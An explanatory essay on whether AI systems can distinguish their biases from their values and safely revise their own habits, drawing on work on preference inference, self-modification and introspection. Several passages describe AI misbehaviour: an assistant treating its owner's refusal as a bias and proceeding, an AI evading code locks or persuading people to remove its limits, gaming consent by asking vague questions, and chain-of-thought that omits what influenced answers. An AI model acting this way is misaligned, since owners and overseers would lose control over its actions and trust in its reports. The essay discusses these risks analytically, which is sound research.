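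*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* limits its claim to well-characterised failures, which are those someone can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about failures that nobody can measure yet. It argues that much of the research needed to make AI systems safe consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, and that AI systems doing this research could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The work would look convincing, and everyone involved would be confident in a model that was still faulty.

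## How can a system tell a bias from a value?

An AI can look for its own faults only if it has a standard for what counts as one. Suppose an office assistant asks its owner before it deletes a file or sends an email. It asks 20 times a day, waits five minutes for each answer, and almost always gets approval. The assistant wastes most of those 100 minutes if its goal is only to finish tasks, but it has to ask if its goal includes having the owner's consent.

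For the first goal, the assistant can calculate when asking is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the owner would refuse a deletion, and a wrong deletion takes two hours to undo. Deleting without asking loses 0.02 × 120 = 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the five-minute wait. If the chance of refusal is 10%, it loses 12 minutes, so the assistant should ask. This calculation is irrelevant to the second goal, because deleting the file without asking is a failure even if the owner would have agreed.

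The assistant therefore has to know what its goal is. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to state their goals explicitly, but a language model's habits come largely from training, and its weights contain no explicit statement of what those habits are for. The assistant might try to infer its goal from its own behaviour.

### Three readings of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system cannot tell a bias from a value by observing behaviour alone. They considered an AI that infers what a person wants by watching them, but the proof also applies to an AI that reads a log of its own actions.

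They divide an agent into a reward function, R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, p, which turns those scores into behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

The planner includes all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. Suppose the log shows that the assistant asked before deleting a folder, asked before sending an email, and corrected a typo without asking. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

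| Agent | Score for what it did | Score for the alternative | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with one goal | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Reliably fails at the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Has no goal | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list: ask, ask, go ahead |

The repair depends on the reading. If the assistant is rational, it needs no repair, and if it has no goal, there is nothing to repair it towards. But if it decides that it always fails, it will "correct" itself by deleting folders without permission and asking about typos.

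A longer log would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. The problem also arises with less odd agents. The same behaviour could come from an assistant that wants consent and is good at getting it, or from one that wants finished tasks and is too cautious. For any goal, some planner turns that goal into the observed behaviour.

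### Why not pick the simplest reading?

Simplicity does little to distinguish the three readings in the table, even though an agent that fails every time seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the behaviour, so no reading can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each of the three adds only a few lines to that program, so all are close to the minimum. Reversing both the goal and the planner in any sensible reading produces the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs.

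The two minus signs make the mirror image's program slightly longer. Under a common version of the simplicity rule, each extra bit of program halves a reading's probability, so ten extra bits would make the mirror image about 1,000 times less likely. But program length depends on the programming language. In a language whose standard search routine finds the lowest number, the agent that always takes the lowest score could have the shorter program.

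Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the reading a sensible person would choose is more complicated than the three in the table, because it has to include which habits are biases and how strong each one is. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This part of their case is a conjecture, and a complicated reading could still be the shortest program for complicated behaviour.

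### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about minds that they did not learn from observation alone.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Nobody concludes that the student wanted to miss the deadline. We assume that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out treating the student as an agent that always fails. We may also know what the student wanted on other occasions. If they also underestimated how long three other essays would take, and clearly wanted to hand those in on time, we can estimate how optimistic they are and allow for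 it when we interpret the late paper.

Shah and colleagues tried both assumptions on simulated agents with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. They trained a neural network to learn how the agents planned, then used it to infer what the agents wanted. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the harm from this inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

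A known bias can make a goal easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the one it prefers, so its choice reveals its preference.

In other cases, knowing the bias leaves the main question open. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe an agent that discounts hyperbolically and is thinking of joining a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit one step after that is worth 30:

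value before joining = −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

value after joining = −16 + 30/2 = −1

The agent joins, and then prefers to go home. One could call either joining or going home the mistake. Skalse and Abate point out that "best" has no single meaning for such an agent. They prove that, in general, one cannot learn enough about its rewards from its behaviour to identify the right policy.

### Looking inside

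A system that can read its own code can use more than its behaviour to tell a bias from a value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand.

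Alice's choice fits both explanations, but her algorithm might fit only one. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm could tell which version she was using, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" actually represented her chance of winning.

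An AI may be able to read in its standing instructions, in plain English, that it should ask before deleting files because the owner has a right to decide. Its weights have no such labels. Huang and colleagues tried to locate biases in models' activations, but their results were inconclusive.

How a system treats its own habits is another clue. *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* describes an agent that anchors on random numbers but, when it knows about this effect, stops its future self from seeing the number. That is a good reason to call the anchoring a bias by the agent's own standard. But an agent can change its mind about whether a habit is a bias. A commenter gives the example of a philosopher who takes heroin and keeps changing their view of whether the drug serves their real preferences, although the experience stays the same.

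Good assumptions and access to a system's internals can therefore rule out many interpretations of its behavior, including the absurd ones. They help less when the system itself is undecided about a tendency, and they cannot show that people would approve of its goal.

### Curiosity and a calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take up that last problem in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to change itself freely will fix whatever it considers a flaw, which may differ from what people consider a flaw. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably be more dangerous, and would have no reason to use the new abilities to become kind.

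Their example of something an AI might remove is curiosity. People investigate things partly because they enjoy finding out. An AI could instead calculate the value of information:

value of information = expected result of the best decision with the information − expected result of the best decision without it

The AI would investigate whenever this value was larger than the cost. Suppose digging up an odd patch of ground costs 1, and buried treasure would be worth 500. If the chance of treasure is 1 in 200, digging brings in 2.5 on average, so the AI would dig. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, digging brings in 0.5 on average, so it would not. A curious person might dig in both cases.

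Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that an AI could manage without an instinct for curiosity, even when the odds of a discovery are unknown, as with treasure under a particular patch of ground. It could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and set aside some time for things that look pointless. It might also do this better than people, who were long satisfied with an angry Thor as the explanation of lightning and, as students, are often bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation.

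This is a claim about performance, which one could test by letting two systems explore the same environment and comparing what they find. It is plausible for a system with plenty of computation and reasonably accurate beliefs. But the calculation takes time, and an overconfident AI could stop exploring too soon, as the slot-machine player did. An AI with less computation might do better with a crude urge to explore. Yudkowsky and Soares call the calculation only the most likely outcome, and they make an exception for an AI that prefers to explore in an emotional way.

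They also claim that replacing curiosity would be a loss even if the AI discovered just as much, because people value the pleasure of discovery for its own sake. Comparing how much is discovered with and without curiosity can't test this claim, since it depends on what one values. Someone could accept that a calculation would work as well as curiosity and still deny that anything was lost, as most people would for a program that searches for gas leaks.

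Telling the AI how much it would enjoy being curious would not persuade it, because it would judge the change by its present goals. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes refuses to become happier because it would then make fewer cubes.

The office assistant could replace its questions in a similar way. Suppose it builds a model of its owner that predicts 98% of the answers, and asks only when the model is unsure. This would prevent most unwanted deletions in much less time, but if the questions were there so that the owner could decide, the assistant takes that decision away whenever it relies on the model.

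### Building in limits

Some designers might want an AI to keep a limitation regardless of its effect on performance. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting an AI's memory and speed and giving it some human biases, so that it stays no more capable than a person. The planning fallacy, for instance, would prevent it from planning a successful takeover. Status quo bias would make it prefer inaction, and the spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave the same however closely it was supervised.

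Familiar biases might also make an AI easier to predict. The forum post *Biased AI heuristics* points out that people understand human biases fairly well, and would have much more trouble with an AI whose biases were unfamiliar. But these biases could do harm. An AI with the planning fallacy would underestimate the time needed for a safety repair as well as for a takeover. An AI with confirmation bias, which is also on Trazzi and Yampolskiy's list, would hold a mistaken belief about what helps people as firmly as a correct one. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that some of the biases on their list can lead to irrational behaviour, and they recommend caution.

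An AI that could rewrite itself might soon remove its limits. To prevent this, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest encrypting its code or building in a rule against rewriting it. The AI might then try to talk people into changing the code, but they argue that an AI of at most human intelligence would not be persuasive enough. People often persuade one another to do unwise things, so this is not much protection. An AI that regarded its limits as obstacles might also leave its own code alone and write a second program without them, as Omohundro expected. Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that a ban on self-improvement could be very hard to enforce, and might even make it harder for people to correct the AI.

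### Limits that a system values

A lock would be unnecessary if the system did not want to remove the limit. Someone who values honesty does not consider it a defect in their ability to lie. Likewise, an assistant trained to value consent would consider a faster version that never asked for it to be a worse assistant. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument offers limited support for this, since an AI that fixes only what it considers flaws would keep asking. Everitt and colleagues' results for an agent that always chooses perfectly also support it.

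Getting a system to value the right thing is harder. Training that rewards an assistant for asking might teach it to value a recorded "yes", and it could collect more of those by asking vague questions when the owner is busy. Or it might learn to care about what the owner wants but not about consent. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that served human preferences as well as possible would take control away from an irrational human. Such an assistant could treat the owner's refusal as a bias and go ahead. In ordinary tests it might ask as often as an assistant that valued consent, in which case developers could not tell the two apart by counting questions.

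A model may also have many conflicting tendencies. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that early progress in giving an AI humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" once the AI reflects and decides that it would rather have others. This is a real danger if the AI's preference for asking for consent is weak and conflicts with a strong preference for finishing tasks. The danger is smaller if the preference for consent also governs how the AI changes itself, so that it asks before editing the rule about asking. Nobody has shown how to train that reliably, or that it is impossible.

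A limit is easier for an AI to value if it doesn't depend on a false belief. The planning fallacy and the spotlight effect work only while the AI believes something false, and an AI that wants accurate beliefs will have evidence against them every time a job runs late or nobody turns out to be watching. But the assistant that asks permission can know exactly how long it waits and how rarely the owner refuses, and still ask. For the same reason, a designer who wants an AI to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching would do better to train it to value consistency than to make it believe it always has an audience.

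## What would a system need in order to tell a mistuned setting from a useful heuristic?

An AI that knows what it values still has to work out which of its habits serve those values, and it can't reliably judge a habit by how it looks. Double-checking, for example, looks wasteful in any month without errors. The AI could ask why a habit exists, see whether the habit responds to changed conditions, adjust it before deleting it, try the change on copies of itself, and keep the change reversible while an independent evaluator judges it. Each of these five tests can mislead if the AI relies on it alone.

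### Why does the habit exist?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest a question for anyone who wants to enhance the human body: if the change would be an improvement, why haven't we already evolved that way? They give three kinds of good answer, each with a counterpart in a neural network.

| Why there is room for improvement | In people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
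| Conditions have changed | The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which mattered more when food was scarce | Favouring common numbers helps to predict text but not to count letters |
| The goals differ | Anxiety and jealousy may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but they make people unhappy | Raters may reward confident answers, while a user needs to know how far to trust them |
| The process had limits | Evolution cannot make a titanium skeleton, and it needs many generations to spread a small improvement | Training may end before it removes a fault, or may be unable to remove it in small steps |

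If none of these answers fits, the proposed improvement may have a drawback that nobody has noticed. For example, stimulants let people sleep less. That would be a clear gain if sleep only saved energy, but sleep has other functions that scientists don't understand well, so Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe compare their question to Chesterton's fence in an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). In G. K. Chesterton's story, a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to find out first what it is for.

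A coding agent might reread every file just before editing it. If its records show that it started doing this after another program changed some files while it was working, and that program is gone, the agent can probably stop. If the records don't explain the habit, it should be more careful about dropping it.

How careful a system should be about removing a habit it can't explain depends on how thoroughly training has tested that habit. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% could take 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Training is also slow to remove faults that hardly affect the score. A habit that matters in one task in a million may therefore be an accident, and the system's failure to explain it is only weak evidence that it has a hidden benefit.

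The forum post *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* applies the question to people's biases. A hunter-gatherer who heard that a lion had eaten someone had good reason to worry, because the victim probably lived nearby. A modern American who hears about a shark attack may be hearing about the only one that year. News reports have therefore made the heuristic of judging danger by remembered stories less reliable. But a commenter who had written a thesis on Bostrom and Sandberg's method objected that a trait's history often reveals little about how it works now. For example, the coding agent might have started rereading its work because of another program, but the rereading might now catch the agent's own mistakes.

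An apparent bias may also not be one. Psychologists who doubt that people are irrational have four other explanations for answers that look wrong: a momentary lapse, too little computing capacity, the wrong standard for judging the answer, or a different understanding of the question. For example, many people reject the argument "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk," even though it is logically valid.

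Someone who rejects it may have been distracted, or may find it hard to set aside what they know about whales. They may think the question is whether whales walk, in which case they are right. One might also argue that logical validity is the wrong standard, because people usually do better when they use what they know.

An AI could check these explanations by repeating the question, allowing more computation, comparing the answers with another standard, and rewording the question. It should require evidence for whichever explanation it accepts, because it could use the four to excuse almost any mistake. If it deleted its habit of using background knowledge, it would score better on logic tests but do worse at most of its other work.

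### Does the habit change when it should?

A well-tuned heuristic should adjust when its benefits or drawbacks change. The gardener should shrink her estimate less as she measures more plants, and a smoke alarm should ring less readily if false alarms become more harmful. An AI can test its own habits by varying the amount of data, the harm a mistake does, or the time available, and checking whether the habits adjust.

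Suppose that an AI double-checks every calculation. Each check takes one minute and catches an error in 1 task out of 1,000. The average value of a check, in minutes, is:

value of a check = (1/1,000 × time the error would waste) − 1

An error in a shopping list wastes 30 minutes. Checking the list saves 0.03 minutes on average but takes 1 minute, for a net loss of 0.97 minutes. A mistaken bank transfer takes 5,000 minutes to sort out, so the same 1-minute check saves 5 minutes on average, for a net gain of 4 minutes. If the AI checks both equally often, its habit is mistuned, and it should stop checking shopping lists but keep checking transfers.

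A habit that never changes may still be useful. If the gardener halves every average, however many plants she has measured, her estimates from two plants are still much more accurate than if she left the averages alone. She could improve the rule by adjusting it to the number of plants, but that doesn't mean she should drop it.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a habit must be useful because it changes with the situation. A scale that reads 10% heavy adds 1 kg to a 10 kg dog and 8 kg to an 80 kg man. The error grows with the load but is useless at either weight. An AI should therefore use the benefits and drawbacks of a habit to predict which way it would change if it were useful, before running the test.

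Some habits will seem to respond to a change by chance. If an AI tests 20 useless habits under three changes each, and each of the 60 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false positive, it should expect three false positives. It can repeat the comparisons that gave positive results on new cases before drawing conclusions.

Longer reasoning is also an imperfect test of whether a bias comes from limited computation. Oh and Gobet describe evidence that language models seldom recover from a poor initial approach, and that this lowers their performance by nearly 20%. A bias that survives longer reasoning might disappear if the model started over, so starting over is worth trying as well as reasoning for longer.

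### Turning a habit down

Before deleting a habit, an AI can try it at several strengths, including zero, which is equivalent to deletion. It can then choose the strength that works best on new cases.

The system should try removing a bias entirely, even if reducing it slightly makes things worse. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people still have an appendix because evolution could not shrink it gradually. A smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, although our ancestors might have been better off with none. An AI that only made small adjustments could likewise keep a bias it would be better off without.

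In an ordinary program, the strength of a habit may be a number that the AI can edit, but in a neural network the AI first has to find something that controls the habit. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt had encouraged or discouraged a heuristic, and these were right 97.8% of the time on average. Controlling the bias was harder. When they steered the activations to reduce it, most of the biased responses remained, and the Qwen model lost some of its other abilities.

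When the AI suspects that two errors compensate for each other, as the planner's low guesses and padding do, it should test correcting each one alone and both together. Removing only the padding adds 28 hours to the planner's error of 2, and correcting only the guess adds 38. Making both changes reduces the error to zero, whereas adding their separate effects would predict an error of 2 + 28 + 38 = 68 hours. The planner should therefore not judge either change by its separate result.

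Ten suspected habits form 45 pairs, so testing the original system, each single change and each pair takes 56 versions, while testing every combination takes 1,024. An AI can save work by starting with habits that affect the same quantity, or that it acquired at about the same time. A search through pairs could still miss three errors that cancel only as a group.

### Trying the change on copies

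A system that runs on a computer can make these comparisons without risking its only working version. Sotala, drawing on work by Carl Shulman, suggests that a digital mind could create thousands or millions of copies of itself, modify them in different ways, test them over a long period, and delete those whose changes turned out to be harmful or useless.

Many copies are little help if their tests leave out the cases that matter. If double-checking catches an error once in 1,000 tasks, the chance that a test of 100 tasks contains no such error is:

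0.999^100 = 0.905

About 90% of the time, the copy that skips the check will therefore look just as accurate as the original, and faster.

A longer test gives more protection. If a copy completes n tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

Even a 0.1% error rate is too high for the bank transfers. Skipping the check saves one minute and a mistake wastes 5,000 minutes, so skipping it saves time overall only if the copy makes a mistake less than once in 5,000 transfers. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 transfers without a mistake.

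It is quicker to create the rare cases on purpose. The AI could put errors into 100 calculations and count how many each version misses. Suppose the original misses 5 and the copy without double-checking misses 60. If 1 real transfer in 1,000 contains an error, the average losses are:

original: 1/1,000 × 0.05 × 5,000 = 0.25 minutes per transfer

copy: 1/1,000 × 0.60 × 5,000 = 3 minutes per transfer

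The copy saves one minute but loses an extra 2.75 minutes, so the AI should keep the check. This result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and on knowing how often real ones occur. Nobody can plant a kind of error that they haven't thought of, so the copies also need to do a lot of ordinary work.

Small risks can also add up over many changes. If each of 100 changes causes failures in just under 0.1% of tasks, the final version could fail in almost 10% of them. The AI should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one.

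Running copies in parallel saves time, but it can miss effects that build up slowly. If a change makes an AI store one wrong note a day, 300 copies that run for one day will each have one wrong note, while a single copy that runs for 300 days will have 300 and may have started to rely on them.

### A way back and an outside judge

Some harm appears only later, so the AI needs a saved version of itself and a reason to restore it. Sotala warns about wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. For example, a human mind running on a computer might escape its grief by making itself believe that its dead friends are alive, and afterwards it might not want to be repaired.

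A person, or a program the AI can't edit, should be able to restore the AI's old version. Restoring it won't undo what the new version has already done, such as sending money to the wrong account. So for its first few weeks, the new version could handle only tasks whose results are easy to reverse, while the old version does the rest.

The person or system that judges the change should not have the bias the AI is trying to fix. For instance, models tend to overrate their own work, so a model that judges its own repair may approve a change that only brings its answers closer to its own preferences.

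Adding a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmful changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, 20% still do. Two judges built on the same model may be closer to the second case, even if one is instructed to be strict.

The AI's developers can test the judges for a suspected bias by giving them cases with known answers in which that bias would lead to the wrong verdict. They should not replace the judge and the system at the same time, because they could not then tell which replacement had improved the score. They should accept a change only if it improves the score by more than the likely measurement error, as the two-gate rule requires.

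### Can a model report its own biases?

Much of this testing would be unnecessary if a model could observe what drives its answers and report it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested a simple form of this ability in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations in a later conversation to inject the concept without mentioning it, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought and what it was about.

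Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best injection location and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Its reports were therefore at least sometimes based on its internal state.

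The model did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Lindsey also warns that the model may make up the other details it gives, such as how the thought felt.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Claude's answers, where it made no sense, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that answer, Claude accepted the word as intentional. A model might also mistake the effects of a bias for something it meant to do.

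*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how much a model's reports about its own internal states depend on training. Before its later training, Gemma 3, Google's open 27-billion-weight model, reported injected concepts about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. After that training, it detected 10.8% of injected concepts and gave no false alarms. The researchers then removed a pattern in its activations linked to refusing requests. Detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%, though the model both detected and correctly named only 24.1% of the concepts.

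Even the improved detector would be hard to use if injections were rare. If 1 conversation in 100 contained one, the model would detect an average of 0.64 injections and give 7.2 false alarms per 100 conversations, so about 92% of its alarms would be false.

A "no" is not strong evidence either. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was most likely to answer "no" whether or not it had received an injection. The injection still left a signal in the model's outputs, and better prompts made it much easier to detect.

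Detecting a bias is probably harder than detecting an injected concept, because an injection is a sudden disturbance that doesn't fit the conversation. A model that always favours the first option has no unusual state to notice, since the bias is part of how it normally works.

Models are also poor at predicting what they will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how often models did things such as giving in to pushback, and asked the models to predict these rates. A model's predictions about itself were no more accurate than its predictions about capable AI agents in general. Other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. The models also predicted that they would behave better than they did.

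Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. An AI that studied itself this way would then need to measure its behaviour again.

The reasoning a model writes before giving an answer can leave out what influenced that answer. To test this, researchers add a hint to a question, find the cases where it changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study found that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left the hint out. For some kinds of hint, they acknowledged its influence as little as 25% of the time.

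Results vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, meaning their explanations more often matched what had influenced them. The comparison used only hints that tempted a model to agree with the user.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its experiments use hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by one of the options. Such a hint might lead a model to think of a fact that supports the professor's answer and then rely on it. The model's written reasoning would be accurate but incomplete if it mentioned only the fact. An AI looking for biases also needs to know that the hint influenced the reasoning, because the same model might have found a different fact if the professor had preferred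 a different answer.

Self-reports can still suggest what to test. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right, which would help an AI decide when to double-check. The paper itself compares a model's explanations with the pattern of its choices. If a model's explanation for choosing a flat is the price, but its choice changes when someone reverses the list, that change is better evidence of how it chooses than the explanation is.

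### The first option on the list

Huang and colleagues found a preference for the first option in all three models they studied, and this preference is a good candidate for all five tests. A shopping assistant that picks one of three products for its user, for example, might have a similar preference.

The assistant might have learned the preference from text in which the best item often comes first, as in search results. The preference would then be useful in a shop that lists its best matches first, but no longer useful in one that shuffles its products. Or the preference may be a fault that training never removed.

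The assistant can test its preference for the first product by viewing the same three products in all six possible orders, sometimes with a note that the list is ranked and sometimes with a note that it is random. If it chooses the first product 78% of the time in both cases, it is ignoring whether the list is ranked, which is what would make the preference useful. It can also check whether the preference weakens when the products cost more or when it has longer to think.

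If nothing changes the preference, the assistant could score each product separately and add a bonus for the first one only when it ranks the list, trying several sizes of bonus, including zero. It should also look for errors that interact with this one. For example, it might give 10 extra points to the first product and 8 to any product with a long description, in a shop where the first description is usually short. The table shows the first product's unfair advantage over one with a long description.

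| | Length bonus kept | Length bonus removed |
|---|---|---|
| First-place bonus kept | +2 | +10 |
| First-place bonus removed | −8 | 0 |

Removing only the first-place bonus would replace a small error with a larger one in the opposite direction.

Next, the assistant tries the repaired version on copies. Perhaps this shop moves recalled products to the bottom of the list, so the old preference kept the assistant away from them by accident. If only 1 list in 1,000 contains a recalled product, a test of 100 purchases will probably miss the problem. A test on 100 lists that do contain one should reveal it, and the assistant can add a check for recalls before it drops the preference.

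The shop can judge the new version by how many products customers return and how they rate the rest. Asking the same model which of two purchases was better would be a poor test, because it might pick whichever one it was shown first. For the first month, the new version buys only products that customers can return, and the old version handles everything else. If the shop later starts listing its best matches first, the assistant can test the bonus again and restore as much of it as helps.
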